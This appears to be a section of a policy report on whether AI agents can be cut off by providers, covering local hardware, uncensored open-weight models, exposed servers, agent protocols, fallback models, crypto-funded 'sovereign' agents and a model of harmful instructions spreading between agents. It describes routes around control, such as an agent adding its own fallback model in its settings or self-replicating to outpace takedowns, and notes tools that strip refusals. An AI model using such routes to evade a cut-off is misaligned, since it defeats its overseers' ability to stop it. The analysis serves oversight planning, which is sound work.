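By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best hosted models in early December. Anyone can download it, but hardly anyone owns a machine that can run it, because all the weights have to fit into fast memory at once. For a model of that size, this takes a rack of expensive equipment. Much smaller models fit on a gaming PC and can do a fair amount of ordinary agent work. So whether an operator can manage without any outside company depends mostly on how good a model the agent needs.

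### Fitting the weights into memory

The memory that a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Developers often publish weights at two bytes per parameter, and people who run models on their own machines usually compress them to about half a byte. The loss seems small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 82.9% and the original 83.5%, according to a post on Nvidia's developer forum, *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound*. (Small errors could still add up over a long agent task, which a multiple-choice test wouldn't show.)

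Kimi K3, the model that Moonshot trained further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Large models run on accelerators, which are processors built for this kind of calculation, and a common type has 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights alone would fill seventeen and a half of these, so an operator needs at least 18. Smaller open-weight models need far less:

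| Model | Parameters | Weights at half a byte each | 80 GB accelerators to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 17.5 GB | 1, or a high-end gaming card |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1, or a high-end gaming card |

Real files are somewhat larger because some parts of a model compress badly. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about running models at home, used a 20 GB file for a 35-billion-parameter model. That still leaves 12 GB free on a gaming card with 32 GB.

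The free space matters because a model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and an agent's history can get very long. Kimi K3 needs less of this memory because three out of four of its attention layers, the parts that draw on earlier text, use a fixed amount however long the text is. The same design cut memory use by up to 75% in an earlier experimental model from Moonshot. Kimi K3 might realistically run on three servers with eight 80 GB accelerators each, which leaves about 500 GB for working memory. One server would be enough if it had eight of Nvidia's newer 288 GB accelerators.

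Small models can also have plenty of room for long histories. The forum post describes running Qwen3.8-27B on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer Nvidia sells for AI work. The machine had room for 2.56 million tokens of text alongside the model, enough for two conversations of a million tokens each.

### Speed, price and power

To write one token, a processor has to read from memory every weight the model uses for that token. Qwen3.8-27B uses all of its weights every time. A DGX Spark can read about 273 GB per second, so with a 17 GB model file it can write at most about 16 tokens per second without special techniques. This fits the 15 to 30 tokens per second that Willison (2026) reports for a DGX Spark and a high-end MacBook in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*. One technique, in which a mechanism that needs less computation guesses several tokens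 ahead and the model checks them together, made the Spark about 72% faster. OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Luna writes 184 tokens per second.

Many models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Kimi K3 uses an estimated 50 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 25 GB at half a byte each. This makes it much faster than its size suggests, but the next token may need different weights, so the machine has to keep all 1.4 TB available.

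A patient operator could therefore run Kimi K3 on a server with two terabytes of ordinary memory and hardly any accelerators. If the server read 500 GB per second from memory, it could generate at most 20 tokens per second, and probably far fewer in practice. It would also be slow to process a long history, which depends on computing power. These delays would be a problem for an agent that has to answer customers, but might not be for one that looks for a way into a company's network overnight.

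The prices differ as widely as the sizes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the 32 GB gaming card, cost under $2,500 in August 2025, according to Epoch AI. Willison mentions a price of half a million dollars for datacentre-class hardware.

Few operators could justify buying half a million dollars of hardware for one agent. When Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output and $0.30 per million tokens of input that the model had recently processed. At those prices, an agent that sends a history of 100,000 such input tokens at every step and gets back 500 tokens costs about 4 cents per step. At Kimi K3's hosted speed of 62 tokens per second, running the agent without pause would cost about $400 a day, so it would take more than three years to spend half a million dollars. Owning the hardware makes more sense for a company with hundreds of agents, because one installation can serve many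 of them at once.

Renting accelerators is cheaper than buying them for short jobs. Rates vary a lot, but 24 accelerators at $3 an hour each would cost about $1,700 a day. A gang that expects to steal a million dollars in a week could afford that, though it is too much to pay for an assistant that sorts email.

The two kinds of machine also differ in how much power they use. An 80 GB accelerator like Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 24 of them would draw nearly 17 kilowatts before cooling, about as much as a dozen portable heaters. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts and runs from an ordinary socket.

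### How good is the best model on one machine?

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single RTX 5090 matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. It said the real lag might be somewhat longer, since small models are more often tuned for benchmarks.

The newest comparison puts small models closer than that. Tunguz reports that Qwen3.8-27B, released on 14 August 2026, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. GLM-5.2, a model 28 times its size, had scored 51 two months earlier. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the first closed model to reach 51 was GPT-5.4 in early March. No closed model can have reached 52 before then, so Qwen3.8-27B was at most about five months behind at release. If no better small model has come out since, the gap could be up to nine months by early December.

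Models of this size have improved faster than some specialists expected. Osman (2026) forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. On this index, it took two months from GLM-5.2's release. Models for larger consumer machines have also improved quickly. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the best score of any open-weight model that ran on a 128 GB MacBook rose from 10 to 47 between May 2024 and May 2026, although the most memory Apple offered in a laptop stayed the same.

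Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a much larger gap. In its September edition, the best model that runs on a single GPU is 23 points below the top of the index, and the best that runs on a single server is ten points below. The top score was then about 60, so the best single-GPU model in Mozilla's comparison scored about 37, and the comparison evidently leaves out Qwen3.8-27B.

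Still, the small model's score of 52 probably overstates its ability. Qwen3.8-27B used 160 million tokens on the index, compared with a median of 43 million for models of its class, so it gets some of its score by thinking for a long time. Willison asked it for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle and got an excellent one after 21 minutes. With the reasoning switched off, the drawing took just over two minutes and was clearly worse. A small model also stores fewer facts than a large one. Willison judged that Qwen3.8-27B would have rivalled the best closed models of a year before. For real work, a lag of nearly a year therefore seems a better guess than five months.

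A model that far behind can do quite a lot. Willison connected Qwen3.8-27B to Pi, a simple coding agent, and asked how logins worked in a software project. The agent opened several files and gave a solid answer. It then wrote and tested a program that converted its own session log into a readable document. Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, software for running models locally, used the previous version almost daily for a month and a half, but for "small mundane tasks".

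Tunguz compared local models with a hosted one on 25 venture-capital tasks, such as researching startups and summarising articles. Another model scored the answers blind. Qwen3.8-27B, run locally, and the hosted DeepSeek V4 Flash both averaged 8 points out of 9, but Qwen took 7.2 seconds per answer and V4 Flash took 1.1. V4 Flash is a fast, cheap model, not one of the strongest, and most of the answers were short.

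On this evidence, the small firm whose agent read email and bought toner could probably have run it on a good gaming PC, with slower replies and a few more mistakes. The evidence doesn't show that a model this size can carry out a long attack on a company's network. The open-weight models that did fairly well in AISI's hacking tests were much larger.

### Most people still rent

Relatively few operators who could run their own model choose to. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, 24% named maintenance, and 23% named the complexity of deployment and hosting. Only 17% complained that the models weren't good enough. Companies were also 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into production than closed ones.

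A company that doesn't want this work can pay an inference host by the token, or rent machines from a cloud and install the model itself. The investment firm Activant Capital writes that large businesses mostly use the big clouds' own model services, to meet legal requirements and control costs. Companies often have to rent in some form to use the largest open-weight models, because running them in-house takes a room full of hardware.

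An agent that runs on Kimi K3 therefore usually still depends on a host that could stop it, but that host may be any company with enough accelerators, in any country. Some hosts also advertise that their models refuse very little. Venice.ai commissioned a version of a Mistral model with its refusals removed, and charges $0.20 per million input tokens for an uncensored model, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). Venice could still close a customer's account, but only fairly blatant misuse would stand out from what its other customers do.

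### From the host to the internet provider

Suppose a thief's agent has been breaking into small firms, and every inference host has closed the thief's accounts. The thief rents three servers from a cloud company and installs Kimi K3 on them.

The cloud company can switch the servers off within minutes once it knows which ones they are. It has the customer's name and payment details, which may be false, and can see how hard the machines are working, but it doesn't normally see the prompts. Only the thief has a log of the model calls, so planting a marker and searching a provider's log for it wouldn't work. A victim might instead trace the attack to one of the cloud company's network addresses, and the company could look up which customer was using it. But if the agent program runs elsewhere and only sends prompts to the rented servers, the address leads to another machine.

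Ansari reviews proposals to use cloud companies in this way. Egan and Heim want the US government to make these companies verify the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power for AI, much as banks verify theirs. The proposal was meant for training, where a few large customers rent thousands of accelerators for months. Inference is harder to supervise because programs send huge numbers of small requests. The thief's three servers, with 24 accelerators, would fall somewhere in between, and an identity check might catch someone who rented them under a false name. But renting a single GPU to run a small model looks the same as a student project.

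If the cloud company won't act, the data centre that houses its machines could cut their power or disconnect them. The data centre may be a separate business whose only customer is the cloud company. In that case it wouldn't know which machines the thief is renting, and may have to disconnect other people's as well. This would be reasonable against a cloud company that knowingly serves criminals, but very disruptive against a large legitimate cloud.

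When a thief runs a model on hardware at home, the internet provider is the only provider that can still intervene. Disconnecting the house doesn't stop the model, which can run offline, so the agent could keep working through files it has already stolen. But it couldn't reach new victims or send anything out until the thief found another connection, such as a phone. This would interrupt most kinds of online crime, though perhaps only briefly.

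Each of these companies can also be in a different country from the victim. A court order that an American cloud company would obey the same day might take months to affect a host abroad, if it had any effect at all.

### Chips that need permission to run

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a more direct control. An AI chip would have an "operating license" and would not work without valid authorisation, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Whoever issued the licences could then stop a machine without help from the host, the cloud or the owner. In principle this would also reach local models, which no other method in this section can do.

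Chips with some of the necessary features already exist, but CNAS accepts that they would need much stronger protection against skilled tampering. The countries with access to these chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all the most advanced chips. If one large manufacturer stayed out, operators who feared losing their licence could buy its chips instead.

The design has two more limits. Each licence covers a chip rather than an agent, so the authority would have to find out which chips the agent was using, and disabling them would also stop everyone else who shared them. The mechanism also wouldn't affect hardware that people already own. A model like Qwen3.8-27B runs on gaming cards and laptops, and it is hard to imagine governments requiring a licence for every one of those. Licensed chips might in time give governments some control over models the size of Kimi K3,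 but they would come too late to control the small ones.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer can't recall downloaded weights, and the safeguards on its servers don't cover those copies, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* explains. GLM-5.2 had few safeguards to begin with, and it refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark.

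When a model does refuse requests, people quickly modify it to comply. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for such modified models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards, including 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed versions of them. Some of these repositories contain practically the same weights. People make the originals by retraining a model to comply, or by finding and suppressing the internal pattern that goes with refusing. The second method required some knowledge of how models work internally until November 2025, when a free tool called Heretic reduced it to one command. The number of new originals then rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

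Uncensored models are spread mostly by people who didn't make them. These people compress a model for ordinary computers and publish it under their own accounts, on average 2.4 times per original. If Hugging Face removes the original, the copies remain there and in Ollama's separate library. Triangle104, one of the busiest redistributors, had published 936 compressed versions, 11% of the total. That account's models have since disappeared from Hugging Face, but thousands of other compressed versions remained.

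Most models in this collection are not very capable. The largest group, 41%, has between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than even Qwen3.8-27B. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on GitHub that used uncensored models and classified a quarter as openly malicious, for uses such as fraud and malware, but it didn't measure how well they worked. The collection is better evidence of how copies spread. If someone openly published a really dangerous model, uncensored versions would appear in many places within days, and deleting the original would achieve almost nothing.

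### Servers left open to strangers

Nobody can count the models people run on their own machines, but some owners leave theirs open to the internet by mistake. Ollama, one of the most popular programs for running local models, has no built-in password protection, but by default it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. A common way of installing it on servers removes that restriction, and many tutorials tell users to remove it themselves.

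*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a year of daily searches for open Ollama servers across the whole of the older, IPv4 part of the internet. The searches found 10,473 servers on the first day, in February 2025, and 16,059 on the last. They found 152,137 different addresses over the year, but half of these answered on five days or fewer, so that total is a poor measure of how many servers were open at once. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that a search of the Shodan index later in 2026 showed nearly 20,000.

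These figures leave out properly set up servers, which are presumably the majority. They also include some servers that don't run a model themselves, because Ollama can pass requests to a model in the cloud. Still, they show that many people "self-host" on rented servers, since the five networks with the most open servers all belong to cloud or hosting companies. Such a server doesn't depend on Anthropic or OpenAI, but the company that rents it out can switch it off.

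That could be useful, since the owners don't seem very attentive. Xu and colleagues looked at five known security flaws and found that at most 2.9% of the vulnerable servers got the fix while they stayed at the same address. They suggest that cloud companies warn their customers directly.

Someone who has lost access to a hosted model can also use an open server for free. Elzer and colleagues put four decoys imitating Ollama servers on the internet and received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses in 84 days. Most came from automated programs looking for servers and listing their models. Some visitors tried to break in, and others sent requests for the kind of tool use that agents need. An agent running on a stranger's server would have no account for a provider to close. But it would be limited to the models the owner had installed, and the server might become unavailable within a week.

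An agent could in principle make such arrangements without its operator. But in June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues judged that current systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities needed to escape and acquire resources on their own, but that the gap was closing rapidly.

### Borrowing many small machines

Volunteers could also pool their gaming graphics cards to run a model that none of them could run alone. Each machine holds a slice of the model, does its part of the calculation and passes the result to the next. Petals, a volunteer network that started in 2022, ran a 176-billion-parameter model this way at about one token per second.

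The delay comes from the connections between machines. If each 32 GB card holds 25 GB of weights, Kimi K3 needs 56 of them, and every token has to pass through all 56 in turn. At 30 milliseconds per connection, that takes 1.7 seconds per token. A step of 500 tokens would take 14 minutes, compared with 8 seconds from Moonshot, and a job of a hundred steps would take almost a day. Some people would also switch off their computers. If each machine had a 99% chance of staying online for the next hour, the chance that all 56 did would be only 57%. These figures are pessimistic, because better software can replace missing machines and check several guessed tokens in one pass, but the network would probably still be unpleasant to use.

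Split over the internet, GLM-5.2 would need 16 cards and could write about two tokens per second. There is little point in doing this now that a single card can run a model with the same index score. Splitting a model is only worthwhile if it is much better than anything that fits on one machine, and network delay affects those models most.

Another option is to rent whole machines from strangers. Each request goes to one computer that holds the entire model, so the model runs about as fast as it would at home, and the customer can choose a machine with several accelerators. But a marketplace that handles the payments can refuse customers, just as a cloud company can. The machine's owner may also be able to read everything the agent sends, which a thief might want to avoid. It is unclear how many agents use such networks. Commercial hosts are faster and usually cheap enough for ordinary operators,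 so the networks would mainly attract people whom those hosts have refused and who need a better model than their own computers can run.

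## Do open agent protocols make it easier to escape a cut-off?

Open agent protocols make it only a little easier to escape a cut-off. The best-known ones connect agents to tools, other agents and payment systems, but none of them supplies a model. It helps more that most companies that serve models accept requests in much the same format, so an operator who has lost access can often replace one model with another by changing a setting.

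### What each standard connects

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, connects agents to tools. If the shop that sold the toner wants agents to order from it directly, it can write an MCP server, a small program that offers tools such as "search the catalogue" and "place an order". Any agent that supports MCP can then use the shop without custom code. When the model calls one of these tools, the agent's program passes the request to the server. MCP servers can also run on the operator's own computer with the operator's permissions, as Canale and Soulis note.

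Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to one another. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and send tasks to the agent that published it. The firm's agent could have ordered its chairs from the supplier's agent this way instead of by email.

Payment standards such as x402, named after the web's "payment required" status code, let agents buy things. In *When Machines Pay Machines*, msuiche describes an agent that requests some data and gets back a price, such as a tenth of a cent. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request with proof of payment. It needs a cryptocurrency wallet but no account with the seller.

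ERC-8004 is an identity standard for agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. It has one registry for identities, one for customers' feedback and one for independent checks of agents' work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found no live version of this last registry on the blockchains it studied. Identities can also be transferred, so an agent with a good reputation may not be the one that earned it.

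| Standard | Connects an agent to | Effect when a provider cuts the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Tools and data | The tools still work, but the agent can't decide to use them |
| A2A | Other agents | Other agents can finish tasks they have already accepted |
| x402 | Sellers | The agent's program can buy inference without an account, if anyone sells it that way |
| ERC-8004 | A public register | No direct effect |
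| OpenAI's request format | Models | The operator can replace the model by changing a setting |

A2A could leave more work running after a cut-off. If an agent has handed half its tasks to agents that use other providers, only the half it kept stops when its key fails. With x402, closing an account may achieve less, because a seller that identifies customers only by their wallets can't easily recognise a banned customer who returns with a new wallet.

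### Nobody can switch off a protocol

Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the nonprofit Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Soria Parra (2025) reported in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* that MCP had 10,000 active servers at the time and that its developer kits had over 97 million downloads a month. Of the 30 prominent products surveyed in the AI Agent Index (Staufer et al., 2025), 20 support MCP, including 12 of the 13 business platforms, according to the index's website.

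Use has grown quickly since then. By August 2026, ChatGPT users' agents were making 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). The tools have also become more powerful. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools, which found that tools that change something in the world, rather than just look things up, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026.

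A2A is younger than MCP, and there is less evidence about its use. More than 150 organisations supported it by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), but an organisation can support a standard without using it much. In August A2A moved to the same foundation as MCP, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

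The foundation can't stop an agent. A protocol is a published set of rules that each company follows on its own machines, so the agents' messages don't pass through the foundation. If Anthropic refuses to serve Claude to an operator, that operator can still use MCP with another model.

MCP does make one kind of move easier, which is switching from one company's hosted agent to another's. Some agents, such as ChatGPT's, run largely on the model provider's servers, so an operator who loses the account loses the agent program as well as the model. If the operator's tools use MCP, they will also work with a competitor's agent. The operator still has to find that competitor and recreate any instructions and memory stored in the old account.

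### One format for many models

A request in OpenAI's format contains the name of a model, the conversation so far and a list of the available tools. OpenAI designed the format for its own customers, and other companies copied it so that software written for OpenAI would work with their models too. OpenRouter and several inference hosts accept it, as do vLLM and LM Studio, which run models on the operator's own machine. An agent program can therefore send the same kind of request to OpenAI, to a host in another country or to the operator's own machine.

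Other providers also accept requests in Anthropic's format. Moonshot, for example, offers its Kimi coding model at an address that does, according to the OpenClaw manual. A program written only for Claude can often use such an address. The operator changes the agent's address setting (Canale and Soulis give the example of ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL), supplies a key for the new service and may have to change the model's name.

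Compatibility is incomplete. When OpenClaw sends a request to an OpenAI-compatible service instead of OpenAI itself, it leaves out several OpenAI features, including priority processing and hints that help OpenAI reuse work on text it has already processed. Without those hints, an agent that resends a long history at every step may be slower or cost more, but it can still read the firm's mail.

### The 10:20 cut-off with a fallback

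In the first version of the office example, the firm's agent stopped at 10:20 because the firm had listed no second model. Suppose the firm had listed Kimi K2.5 on the inference host Together.

At 10:20 the program sends its prompt to Anthropic, gets the 401 error, and moves to the next model on its list. OpenClaw has a plug-in for each provider, which puts the tool descriptions into the format that provider requires and adds the right key. The program then sends Together the same instructions and history, including the result of the last step. Kimi returns a request to open the next email, and the program opens it with the same login.

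The agent's memory files, schedule and tools haven't moved, because they were never on Anthropic's servers. The shop and the furniture supplier notice no difference. The interruption might last a few seconds, whereas in the first version it lasted from 10:20 until the agent woke at 14:00. Together has no particular reason to be suspicious, because it sees a new customer's agent reading office mail and doesn't know that Anthropic has just closed the account that ran it.

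For this to work, the firm needed an account with Together, a working key and an entry in the settings before 10:20. The agent couldn't have arranged any of this afterwards, because it had no model to make decisions with. But while it still had a model, an agent with access to its own settings could have added the fallback itself. OpenClaw lets operators restrict an agent to a list of approved models, but this is a strong barrier only if the agent can't edit the list.

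### What gets worse after a switch

Developers often refine a prompt through much trial and error with one model, and another model may follow it less well. How much this matters is unclear. Clark describes a benchmark that tested several models in different coding agents. GPT did well in Codex, OpenAI's own program, which suggests that it helps to use a model with the program designed for it. But Z.ai's GLM did well in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes for Claude, so a substitute can also work well in a program designed for a competitor's model.

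Switching models halfway through a long task is harder than switching between tasks. The new model has to continue the old model's plan and may build on mistakes it doesn't detect. It may also accept less text. OpenClaw's default limit for GPT-5.5 is 272,000 tokens when the operator uses a Codex login. If the replacement accepts only 200,000 and the history has reached 250,000, the program has to shorten the history or start again. Some replacements can't read images, which would be a problem for an agent that files scanned invoices.

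When an agent moves to another host, the first provider's safeguards don't move with it, and the new host may have weaker ones or none. In that case, an honest operator loses some protection, for example against an email with hidden instructions for the agent.

These losses are mostly tolerable for routine work. But Notion's switch in June was from one Claude model to another, so it offers little evidence about a forced move to another company's model in the middle of a difficult job.

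### Agents without an owner

Some developers want agents that nobody can stop, including themselves. For *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed 13 people who had worked with such agents and analysed ten recorded talks. These agents hold the cryptographic keys to their own wallets and run on systems that are supposed to prevent anyone from altering them. Supporters' main motive is distrust of people. If an agent alone holds the key to a fund, its developer can't steal the money.

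A blockchain can store an agent's money and enforce simple rules, but it is far too slow to run a language model. Developers therefore use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. It can also produce proof of which program is running inside. One developer told Hu and colleagues that the developer's agent "runs entirely" in such an environment and posts on Twitter from an account the developer can't open.

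The agent's program and keys can be inside the sealed hardware while the model runs elsewhere, which seems to have been the usual arrangement in 2025. A manager at a cryptocurrency company said, "The AI models themselves are not on-chain." A game developer told the researchers that most of these agents would collapse if someone cut off their data feeds or API access. Hu and colleagues write that such agents have no kill switch by default, but this applies to the agent's program, and a model provider can still refuse its calls.

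Developers can put the model in sealed hardware too, since some of Nvidia's newer chips support it. The company that owns the machine then couldn't read the prompts, so it would be much harder to find a harmful agent by searching for a planted marker. But the owner could still unplug the machine without seeing what is inside, which would stop the agent unless it had a copy elsewhere. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, judge that several of the hardware components are ready for limited uses, but that no widely established system yet combines them for agents in production.

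### Who sells inference to an ownerless agent?

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet doesn't make an agent independent, because the companies that run its model or servers can still shut them down. The wallet helps only if somebody will sell the agent a replacement model or server.

One example is Automaton, an open-source agent program from early 2026 that its makers call "sovereign". Each agent must earn the money to keep running. According to Conway Research's *Automaton*, the agent creates a wallet when it first starts and buys computing with cryptocurrency. It switches to a cheaper model when its balance runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero. It buys its server and inference from Conway Cloud, which requires no human account and offers models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Kimi K2.5.

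Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected that the project wasn't self-sovereign because it ran on OpenAI's and Anthropic's infrastructure, CryptoRank reports. This dependence may even make Automaton easier to cut off than an ordinary agent. Conway Cloud could refuse to serve all the agents that depend on it. Anthropic could also refuse to serve Conway, and every Automaton would lose Claude at once, though Kimi might still be available. The number of agents this would affect is unknown, and Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* notes that nobody had yet verified that Conway Cloud works at any meaningful scale.

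*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes what a more independent agent would need to do. It would have to earn at least as much as it spends on inference, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It would also have to start new copies of itself faster than people could take them down, and adapt when its methods stopped working. In April 2026, the paper found no agent that did all of this, but considered one possible in the near term.

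An agent that has to pay for its own model might have little money to spare. In one of the paper's examples, an agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The cheapest model the paper mentions costs about a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 for a week of continuous use. That would leave the agent about $32 for everything else, though an agent that steals might have no trouble paying. The paper also cites a 2025 benchmark in which the best agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects, but models have improved so much since then that this is a poor guide to what agents could earn now.

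Copying doesn't automatically protect an agent against a cut-off. If a hundred copies of an agent run on separate servers but pay for inference through one account, closing that account stops them all. To avoid this, the copies have to use different accounts or sellers, or run the model themselves. OpenRouter already accepts cryptocurrency, according to Qu and colleagues, but it can still refuse a customer.

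An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional predicts that agents will overcome this dependence. It notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face never left OpenAI's computers, so somebody could have shut them down. But it calls it inevitable that some future agents will move their own weights between cloud companies and pay their own bills, partly because some people say they intend to release such agents deliberately. That is a strong claim about something that has not yet been shown to work, but open-weight models do remove one obstacle, because an agent that runs on one can download the weights instead of stealing them. The agent still needs somebody willing to rent it a large enough computer.

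### How many agents would keep running?

A small calculation shows how much depends on switching. Suppose that a group of companies serves a share *h* of all agents and cuts off a fraction *c* of those. A fraction *s* of the agents that lose access switch to another model and carry on. The share of all agents that stop is then *hc*(1 − *s*), and the share that stays active is

1 − *hc*(1 − *s*).

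Suppose the companies serve 80 of 100 agents (*h* = 0.8). If they cut off all 80 (*c* = 1) and 30% of those switch (*s* = 0.3), 24 keep running and 56 stop. The 20 agents that the companies never served also keep running, so 44 remain active. If the companies cut off only 40 of their 80 agents (*c* = 0.5), 12 switch and 28 stop, so 72 remain active.

Whether 44% is low enough depends on what the cut-off is for. It would be too high if each remaining agent could do serious harm by itself, but it could be low enough to stop something that spreads between agents. Agents read one another's messages, and a message can change what an agent does. A developer interviewed by Hu and colleagues said that in an experiment called Spore.fun, people flooded an agent's Twitter feed with posts about a digital token until the agent believed that it owned the token.

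Suppose a harmful instruction makes each affected agent send it to two others, chosen at random. Only active agents can read and act on it. If 44% of agents are active, each affected agent affects 2 × 0.44 = 0.88 others on average. A hundred affected agents would affect 88 more, those would affect about 77, and so on, until the instruction died out after affecting about 730 agents beyond the first hundred. If 72% are active, each affected agent affects 1.44 others on average. The first hundred would affect 144 more, those would affect 207, and the tenth round would affect over 3,800.

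The table keeps *h* at 0.8 and varies the other two numbers.

| Agents of these companies cut off | Of those, switch to another model | All agents still active | New agents affected by each one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 44% | 0.88 | Dies out |
| 100% | 50% | 60% | 1.20 | Spreads |
| 50% | 30% | 72% | 1.44 | Spreads |
| 50% | 80% | 92% | 1.84 | Spreads |

The instruction dies out only if fewer than half of all agents stay active. Even if the companies cut off every agent they serve, the cut-off fails once 37.5% of those agents switch. A shared request format and fallback lists could easily push switching above that level. If 30% switch, the companies have to cut off about 90% of the agents they serve, so the instruction could keep spreading if even one large provider doesn't take part.

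The number of contacts matters just as much. If each affected agent sends the instruction to six others instead of two, the 20% of agents that the companies never served are enough to keep it spreading (6 × 0.2 = 1.2), even if nobody switches.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

All of these numbers are invented. Nobody has counted agents by provider, and the switches that people observed in 2026 don't show what fraction of agents would manage to switch in an emergency.

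The formula also treats *c* and *s* as independent, but they aren't. If only half of the agents lose access, many of them can switch to the companies that still serve the other half, so switching should be more common than in a complete cut-off. The 80% in the table's last row may therefore be more realistic for a partial cut-off than 30%. In a complete cut-off, the remaining hosts may run out of capacity, which would keep *s* low at first and let it rise as they add machines.

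Agents mostly deal with the same colleagues, customers and suppliers rather than with random contacts, so an instruction may keep returning to agents it has already affected and spread more slowly than the calculation suggests. But a few agents, such as one that handles orders for a large shop, have very many contacts. If these agents stay active, the instruction can keep spreading even when the average is below one.

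The calculation also assumes that the instruction works equally well on every model. Some models will ignore it, which slows the spread, but an agent may switch from a model that would have ignored it to one that follows it. If criminals are behind the instruction, their own agents are more likely than the average office assistant to have a fallback or to run on a local model. The 44% that remain active would then include a disproportionate number of the agents the cut-off was meant to stop.

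Finally, an agent that has stopped can still receive messages. If a harmful instruction had reached the firm's inbox during the first version of the cut-off, the agent would have read it when it restarted at 14:00. To end the spread for good, somebody would have to remove such messages, or protect the agents against them, before restoring access.

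## Would providers and governments act in time, and at what cost?

A harmful instruction can keep spreading if even one large provider does not join a cut-off, so many competing companies may have to refuse service at about the same time. Each company bears the losses from refusing, while most of the benefit goes to others, and sometimes a refusal achieves nothing unless competitors refuse too.

### Two reasons to wait

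Suppose providers A and B each serve half the agents in a large fraud. A provider that shuts down its half loses 3 through missed sales, staff time and complaints from customers it cut off by mistake. Each shutdown also benefits each provider by 2, because both risk lawsuits and new regulation while the fraud continues. In each cell, A's result comes first.

| | B cuts off | B waits |
|---|---|---|
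| **A cuts off** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A waits** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A does better by waiting whatever B does. If B acts, A gets 2 by waiting and 1 by acting, and if B waits, A gets 0 by waiting and −1 by acting. The same is true for B, so both wait and the fraud continues, even though both companies would do better if both acted. The table leaves out the victims' losses, so neither company's choice would change even if each cut-off saved the victims 50.

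Now suppose the agents have fallbacks, so an agent refused by A moves to B within seconds. The fraud ends only if both companies refuse. Ending it is worth 4 to each of them, and acting still costs 3.

| | B cuts off | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts off** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **A waits** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

A now wants to act if B acts and to wait if B waits. If A thinks B will act with probability *p*, acting is worth 4*p* − 3 to A on average, so A acts only if *p* is above 75%. Joint action is harder with more providers. If there are seven, each needs the other six to act. Even if each of those six were 95% likely to act, independently of the others, the chance that all six would act is only about 74%. That is below the 75% threshold, so the seventh would do better to wait.

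### What a refusal costs

Closing a single fraudster's account costs a provider very little, and providers do it without being ordered to. Cutting off more customers costs more. In July 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, or about $180 million a day. Halting service for a day wouldn't lose all of that day's revenue, since many customers pay by subscription, but some would switch permanently to a competitor.

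Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that hosted access protects a developer's subscription revenue, its users' dependence and its supply of usage data, whether or not it makes anyone safer. These benefits give developers a business reason to keep models hosted, which preserves their ability to cut off access, but also a reason not to cut off paying customers.

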